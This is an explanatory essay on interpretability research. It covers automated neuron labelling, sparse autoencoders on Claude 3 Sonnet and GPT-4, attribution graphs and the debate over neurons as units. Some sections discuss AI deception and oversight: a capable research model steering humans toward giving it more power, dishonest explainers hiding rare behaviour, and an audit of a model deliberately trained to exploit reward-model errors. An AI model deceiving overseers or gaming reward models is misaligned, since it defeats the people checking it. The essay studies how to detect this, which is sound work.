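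Most explanations scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and when Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on random neurons from every layer, GPT-4's explanations averaged 0.12. OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that most of the neurons these explanations described were not very interesting. GPT-4 also failed to explain many neurons well that the researchers found interesting.

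More capable explainer models wrote better explanations, though the improvement was slow and GPT-4 still did worse than people. But scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. For the method to work on GPT-4, explainers would have to improve faster than the models they studied became harder to explain.

Some of the low scores might have come from the way GPT-4 received the data. Lee and colleagues replaced the list of tokens and numbers with ordinary text, followed by the tokens that activated the neuron most. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The new format raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but made almost no difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

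Changing what GPT-4 had to explain helped much more. The OpenAI researchers took a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, and adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better. After repeating these steps, they reached an average score of 0.718. But the procedure selects directions that are easy to describe, so a high score is no evidence that GPT-2 XL uses them.

OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may be too complicated for a short description or may represent concepts that people have no words for. It also acknowledged that the explanations covered only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects later layers. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might be counting sentences. Since the explanations describe correlations and not mechanisms, even a high-scoring one could fail on unusual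 text.

### Automated interpretability in the Superalignment plan

Two months later, automated interpretability became part of a much larger plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. The team aimed to work out within four years how to get AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. It planned to first build an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

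People would need to know whether they could trust such a researcher. The plan was to automate the search for problematic behaviour and, through interpretability, for "problematic internals". The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

Leike did not think interpretability was sufficient for this, or even strictly necessary, since testing behaviour might be enough. In the AXRP interview he said that the neuron explanations "aren't very good" and that neurons were not quite the right thing to explain. He thought it reasonable to believe that finding a better unit would be much harder than automating the work, but he thought success would take both. He would be impressed by a discovery about a reward model of GPT-4's size, because reward models provide much of the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 had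 not been much use for alignment research when his team tried it, so the plan depended on better models.

### The price of simulation

Bricken and colleagues had ruled out a stricter test of their features, running the model on activations simulated from the written explanations, because the simulator would have to make a separate prediction for each feature at each token. For a layer with 100,000 features and a single context of 4,096 tokens, that comes to

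$$100{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 4.1 \times 10^8$$

predictions. At the prices of October 2023, they estimated the cost at $12,500 to $25,000, which works out at 3 to 6 cents per 1,000 predictions. A context of this length is only a few pages of text. Testing 1,000 of them would cost $12.5 million to $25 million, and doing so for 120 such layers would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Bricken and colleagues thought that cheaper approximations might exist.

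Writing the explanations costs far less than checking them thoroughly. The non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or for $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama 3.1 rate, labeling a dictionary with 100 features for each of GPT-4's roughly 80 million neurons would cost about $7 million, which a frontier lab could afford.

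### High scores on easy examples

Quick checks can be misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the total. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also checked whether the explanation covered text that did activate the neuron.

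On average, only 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanation covered only 50% of the text that activated it. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A simple example shows how an explanation this poor can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the explanation fits them. The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts does, the chance of that is

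$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the false half of the explanation escapes notice 99.5% of the time.

Using only random excerpts creates a different problem. When Bricken and colleagues weighted their examples by how often they occur in ordinary text, the scores of many features fell close to zero. Almost all the weight was on text where the feature is inactive, so a simulator could do well by nearly always predicting zero, and a few false alarms ruined the score of an otherwise good explanation.

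Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identified neurons that matter to the model's behaviour. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have for "2000" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Except in the tests for numbers, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the model did have neurons that mattered for these tasks. But this effect required changing hundreds of neurons together, and the researchers found no task in which changing one was enough.

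Leike had raised the same issue about a neuron that seemed to respond to Canada. He wanted researchers to write new text about Canada and about similar subjects, and check that the neuron responded only to the text about Canada. The failure may also be partly due to using neurons as the unit of analysis. If so, features should do better, as they did in the automated scoring by Bricken and colleagues.

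### Short and vague explanations

Over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues asked whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. A person could ask a colleague what the phrase meant, but the method had no step for clarification. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium because its meaning is exact. But readers would then need training to understand the explanations, which would remove some of the convenience of automating them.

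To explain polysemantic neurons, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of AI agents to split a neuron's activations into separate meanings, explain each one, and revise the explanations after comparing them with the neuron's real activations. The resulting explanations correlate much better with those activations than explanations written in a single pass. Using several explanations answers the complaint about length, but the correlation does not show whether they describe what the neuron does in the model.

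### Trusting the explainer

Bricken and colleagues remarked that "delegating the understanding of AI to AI may not be fully satisfying". Leike warned that a capable model doing alignment research could present its results so that people who acted on them would give more power to that model or a related one.

OpenAI's scoring method offers some protection, because the researchers measure the real activations themselves and a plainly false explanation will predict them badly. In principle, the explainer and the simulator could share a code, so that an explanation predicts well but means something else to a human reader. The researchers checked for this and found that people also preferred the explanations with higher scores. But a dishonest explainer could mislead without a code by leaving out behaviour too rare to appear in the test excerpts. The test would miss the omission, just as it misses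 the error about "2001" in the example above.

Leike's general answer was that checking research is easier than doing it, and that AI assistants can help with the checking. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, worried that people and their assistants might become better at spotting what sounds wrong instead of what is wrong. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and proposed to measure it by training a model to deceive people about something harmless and seeing how hard it was for the model to get past the checks.

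Later research complicated the choice of which model should do the explaining. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own internals generally does better than a different model trained to explain them, even if the other model is much more capable. The best explainer of an untrusted model may therefore be that same model. Because the training examples came from existing interpretability methods, even a perfectly honest model could learn those methods' mistakes.

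### Agents that run their own experiments

The 2023 method gave GPT-4 a fixed set of examples, while later systems let the model choose its own experiments. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, studies image models by generating or editing pictures, measuring how a neuron responds, and using the result to plan the next experiment. For artificial neurons with known roles, people slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to human-written ones.

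In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent to analyze circuits in language models, using Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the heads and MLPs in a known circuit, and had to work out what each one does. In every round it examined the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses, and chose new experiments, such as activation patching on prompts it had written. It took an average of 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

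The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits, including the name-choosing and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and a circuit of 64 heads in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than Claude when it received a batch of results and answered in one pass.

Even the good results were hard to interpret because the models may have already known the circuits. When the researchers asked Claude about the name-choosing circuit without giving it any data, it recited the main groups of heads with their layer and head numbers, making only small errors such as including two extra Duplicate Token Heads. During the experiments, Claude had not mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed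 signs of knowing the circuit. For the LLaMA circuit, Claude could guess much of the published algorithm without running an experiment.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{scrambled result}$$

An agent relying only on memory would do equally well at any $\alpha$. Accuracy hardly changed until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially, so Claude did use the data. The steady accuracy at lower values could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

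The published answers were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

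They therefore proposed a score that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that control where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, those that control what the heads copy (OV), and defined the distance between two heads as

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

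A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping of the name-choosing circuit scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. On the LLaMA circuit, the largest of the six, the human grouping scored 0.17 and the agent's averaged −0.13. The score can show that heads do not belong together, but it does not test the written descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

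### Tests with known answers

Testing agents on unpublished circuits would prevent them from reciting known answers, but people would first have to work out the right answers by hand, and those answers might also be wrong. Building test cases with known answers avoids both problems. Bills and colleagues tested their explainer on artificial activation patterns with known meanings, and the Superalignment plan called for deliberately training whole models to have faults.

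A convincing test would use such planted mechanisms and require the explainer to state its account in advance. The account would have to predict when a component is active on inputs chosen to expose errors, and how changing that component affects the model's output. Some of the explainers should be models trained to mislead, to check whether the test catches them. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on increasingly large models, since the scores in OpenAI's experiment fell as the model being explained grew.

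## Whether the methods work on frontier models

Anthropic's claim that the next obstacle was engineering was based on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic later acknowledged that this left open whether the method would work on large models, which might operate too differently. Within eight months of the claim, two companies had tried the method on models in public use.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

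Anthropic was the first to try the methods near this scale, in May 2024, on Claude 3 Sonnet. Willison placed this model midway between the inexpensive Haiku and "the GPT-4-class Opus", so it was near the frontier but not at it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic reissued two years after first putting it online, reports the results. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The largest had 256 times as many features as the largest autoencoder for the one-layer transformer.

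Runs of this size were too expensive for trial and error, so the researchers fitted scaling laws to smaller ones. For each compute budget, they looked for the best balance between the number of features and the length of training. With that balance, the autoencoder's loss fell roughly as a power law of compute, the kind of regularity Bricken and colleagues had hoped for.

Many of the features were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming error, and forcing it on made Sonnet produce an error message for correct code. Features also formed families, as the optimists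 had predicted. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to eleven more specific ones in the largest.

The dictionaries were far from complete, though. In the largest one, only about 12 million of the 34 million features were live, meaning that they activated at least once. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary tended to have a feature for a concept if the concept appeared more than once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The researchers expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

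### A dictionary for GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. They used 40 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 13 trillion that GPT-4 was trained on, according to the leaked description.

They replaced the L1 penalty with a simple rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

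$$f = \text{TopK}(W_e(x - b))$$

This avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Combined with two changes to the training procedure, it also left only 7% of features dead, even in the largest dictionary. Without those changes, up to 90% died.

The reconstruction error again followed scaling laws, but some of them make the method harder to scale up. The number of training tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for a dictionary of $n$ features, so a dictionary ten times as large takes about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computation. Within the GPT-4 family, at a fixed $k$, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error as smaller models, and adding features reduced that error more slowly.

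For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the number of features. With 128 active features per token, the formula gives an error of 28% for a dictionary of 1 million features, 23% for 16 million and 21% for 160 million. No dictionary, however large, would get below 18%. The researchers hadn't expected this floor. They suggested that the activations might contain noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. If the floor is real, larger dictionaries of this type will not close the gap alone.

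Substituting the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations into GPT-4 gave the clearest measure of what was missing. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss by the method of Bricken and colleagues, which compares the substitution with setting the activations to zero. But the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By the usual rule for dividing compute between model size and data, a model trained with that much compute would have about a third of GPT-4's parameters and a third of its training text.

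Greenblatt had described this pattern in 2023, and 10% is well short of the 90% he wanted. The figure is also for only one layer. Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (July 2024) that studying circuits requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which may increase the loss. Leo Gao, the lead researcher on the GPT-4 dictionary, largely agreed that lost training compute was the better measure.

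People also couldn't interpret everything the dictionary captured. Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They tried the stricter test of running a model on activations predicted from explanations, but only on GPT-2 small, and the explanations were short word patterns that a program can check with little compute. The model run this way did better than a weak baseline that uses only pairs of neighbouring words.

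### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to follow features through the MLP layers as well as identify them. Each feature is usually a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda warn in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the resulting circuits can become intractably large. To avoid this, they used a transcoder, a network that learns to produce an MLP's output from its input through a few active features. The transcoder can replace the whole MLP in the analysis, so researchers don't have to trace individual neurons.

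In March 2025 Anthropic applied a version of this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model. In the new version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{j \le l} W_d^{(j \to l)} f^{(j)}$$

Here $f^{(j)}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $j$, $W_d^{(j \to l)}$ contains the directions those features write at layer $l$, and $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ approximates the output of that layer's MLP. A property the model carries through ten layers can then appear as one feature instead of ten. The dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

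From this the researchers built attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. Anthropic (2025) describes the method in a companion paper:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and record the active features and where every attention head attends.
2. Replace the MLPs with the features and hold the attention weights fixed. Add whatever the features miss back in as error terms, so that the output matches the original exactly.
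3. Calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later one. Because the attention weights are fixed, this is just the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a constant.
4. Remove features that hardly affect the answer, and group and label the rest by hand.
5. Change the features inside the original model, to check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku answers with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". A weaker connection also runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with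 California features taken from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The answer changed to match the new state, which shows that Haiku uses the intermediate step to produce its answer.

Another graph shows how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, and another works out that the last digit must be 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The graph let researchers compare this explanation with the model's actual computation, and the two did not match.

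Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they thought the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of the computation is left in the error terms, and because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs can't show why a head attends where it does. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the features without the error terms gave the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

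Attribution graphs cover a far wider range of behaviour than the circuits of 2022 and 2023, including multi-step recall and arithmetic in Haiku, a model that people use every day. But each graph describes the model's behaviour on a single prompt, while the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small described a whole task. Researchers would need many graphs, and a way to combine them, to give a comparable account of anything Haiku does.

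### Cammarata's case for neurons

Dictionaries and attribution graphs both assume that single neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that assumption at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was a mistake. Cammarata says researchers misread their best-known examples of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them.

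Much of the evidence had come from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type of car. They didn't combine unrelated things, although the superposition hypothesis predicts that they would.

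He thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings started with one and developed the others from it. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think its meanings were unrelated.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% are not yet understood. The term comes from the design of neurons in recent models, whose activation is a product of two factors:

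$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights. Since $u \cdot x$ can be negative, a neuron can add its output direction to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these as separate poles, so a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles.

He contrasts the 90% with two results from 2023. The median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI's labelling experiment on GPT-2 XL found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. This contrast exaggerates the change, because the Anthropic rater looked at examples from the whole range of activation, while Cammarata's estimate depends on how far into the weak activations one looks, where more loosely related meanings appear. A fairer comparison is the 33% of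 neurons that Anthropic's evaluators could interpret from strong activations in a large ordinary model in 2022. Going from 33% to 90% would still be a large gain, some of it due to better tools. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough indication.

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3. If these results hold, researchers can now label most neurons in a model of GPT-4's reported size. The detailed evidence comes from a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 35 billion parameters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%.

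That increase is larger than it looks. If the intact model has a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the training compute on the invented curve that illustrated Greenblatt's measure. GPT-4 lost about as much to an autoencoder at one layer, although the removal here affects every layer. The removal also doesn't involve any explanations, because the remaining neurons keep their exact activations.

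Tigges and colleagues tested explanations separately. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient because random text contains few of the near misses that would expose an overly broad description. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

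### Anthropic's version and the sceptics

Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One exception, a neuron in an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

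The 1% figure does not contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A neuron could be active on Korean text and on citations for different reasons and still push the model towards one kind of output. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Reading single neurons is therefore not enough to explain how a model recalls a fact.

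Other researchers thought Cammarata had claimed too much. Newsroom America reports several of their reactions in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

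Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A label such as "Colorado" describes a neuron's main function, but not how earlier neurons combine to activate it or how later neurons use its output. Someone could label every neuron in a model and still be unable to predict the model's answer to a new question.

In November the group inneratom-ai tested whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues reported holds across models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%:

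| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rises. At two minutes per neuron, one person would need almost five working years to check the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token. This supports the view that AI models would have to do most of the analysis. It is not evidence against Cammarata's main claim, because a neuron can have a clear meaning however many others are active. inneratom-ai plans to study the 90% figure separately.

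Part of the disagreement may come from treating all of a network's internal spaces as alike. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not in MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. The dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4 both described the residual stream, so they could remain useful even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

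### Which predictions held up

Anthropic was right in 2023 that extracting features from a large model was mainly an engineering problem. The method found readable features in Sonnet, and its reconstructions improved predictably with more compute. The prediction that the unexplained share would keep shrinking has held up less well, because that share appears to have a floor in GPT-4.

Greenblatt's objection has held up best. Explanations that looked nearly complete by the usual measure lost the benefit of most of GPT-4's training. Charbel-Raphaël expected explanations of large models to be huge and incomplete, and the attribution graphs fit that expectation. He also doubted that circuit work would get beyond toy problems, but the Dallas example is a modest success in a production model.

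Bushnaq and Cammarata both think the field chose the wrong units, but they draw opposite conclusions. If neurons are readable as they are, Bushnaq was too pessimistic in comparing them to transistors. OpenAI's plan to have AI models label neurons looks better than it did in 2023, when the labels scored worse on larger models. Labels for a model with 35 billion parameters now predict a good deal of what its neurons do.

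### How to settle the dispute over units

To investigate why several meanings share a neuron, researchers could train language models of several sizes on the same text, as Cammarata did with image models, and collect the different things that activate each neuron. If superposition is the cause, neurons in the smaller models should respond to more unrelated things, whereas if Cammarata is right, they should respond to broader categories.

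The judges would need a control, because people are good at finding connections. Cammarata now thinks that a famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, although the original study had ruled out a shared property. Judges should therefore see real groups of meanings mixed, unlabelled, with groups drawn at random from different neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so an untrained model should go through the same procedure.

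Greenblatt's measure could also show whether neurons or learned features are better units for explaining a model. Researchers would write descriptions of both for the same layers, with the same total length. They would then run the model on activations simulated from each set of descriptions, including weak activations, and calculate how much training compute each version loses. The better units are those whose version loses less, even if their individual descriptions seem less tidy.

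The test would have to include a frontier model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron methods work on their unpublished architectures. Only those companies can run the test on their own models.

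## Whether partial explanations are enough to check a model

Neurons and learned features both leave much of a frontier model unexplained, so any check of such a model will have to rely on partial explanations for some time. Those could be enough. To find out whether a model is lying, for example, researchers may only need the part of its activations that differs between honest and dishonest answers. In 2025 two companies tested interpretability tools on practical tasks of this kind and got seemingly opposite results.

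### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether this work was proving useful. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, the autoencoders should already make possible something that simpler methods do not. They tested this by trying to detect harmful requests in users' prompts.

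The simpler method was a linear probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. It gives a prompt with activations $x$ the score

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. The alternative was a probe that reads only $k$ of an autoencoder's features. The team expected this second probe to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of numbers to draw on and can latch onto accidental differences between the two groups, while a few readable features ought to capture the harmful intent itself.

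The researchers used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with harmless ones from Stanford's training data for Alpaca. They made the task harder by wrapping harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only for a word count of the text. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training.

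Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe did this 100% of the time on familiar kinds of prompt and about 99.9% on unfamiliar ones. A probe using only the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted that data well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

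Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.2 percentage points lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the original activations, but 4.8 points lower on unfamiliar prompts. On the unfamiliar prompts, it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. A reconstruction can therefore look nearly complete on ordinary data but lose information that a safety check needs on unusual data.

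This was one task in one medium-sized model, and the team would not have changed its plans because of it alone. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had compared the two kinds of probe on many different data sets, and the autoencoder probes rarely did better. Other groups had reported similar failures when using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information, though Anthropic had found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to bring a major advance and that the field had probably put too much effort into them. They made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

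The researchers had one good reason to keep using the autoencoder, which helped them find misleading clues in their data. While preparing the data, they noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this clue and others like it before training the probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such clues with simpler methods.

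### The hidden-objective audit

A linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect. People checking a new model may have none, because they don't know what is wrong with it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied this situation in the same month. They gave a model invented documents about the errors of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

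Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this aim, and three of them identified it. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways that might reveal the aim, and examining the features of a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only send prompts and failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

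The audit is encouraging, but it does not show how much the autoencoder contributed. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, and the fourth had neither. An outside auditor, or anyone searching trillions of tokens of training data, could not count on finding the documents that revealed the problem.

Later work removed that advantage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. AI agents with access to these descriptions beat the baselines at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. Because the training does not directly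 reward true descriptions, the researchers used independent methods to check their findings from a real audit.

The two results of March 2025 are compatible. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) argues that autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts people already know but are especially good at discovering ones they don't. Single neurons seem to follow the same pattern. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

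### Amodei's target and the reply to it

The audit was one of Amodei's reasons for optimism. His long-term aim was an "MRI for AI", a check-up highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. He thought behavioural tests were unreliable for this because deceit is what the tester is trying to find. He would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5–10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

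Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the full check-up would arrive between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after the systems that most need it. He called this a race, and proposed more research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. The export controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use some of that time for interpretability. Even a two-year lead would be shorter than the gap, so his plan depended on less complete tools being good enough.

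In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field was pursuing the wrong kind of explanation. They pointed out that meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule. They thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph that a person can keep in mind. If someone could, the model could probably be far smaller. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, where the risks often arise.

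Hendrycks and Hiscott backed this up with a list of methods that had excited researchers and then disappointed them. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. The list also included the months of work on Chinchilla and DeepMind's results with autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They also wrote that DeepMind had lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability, but it had done so only for research on autoencoders.

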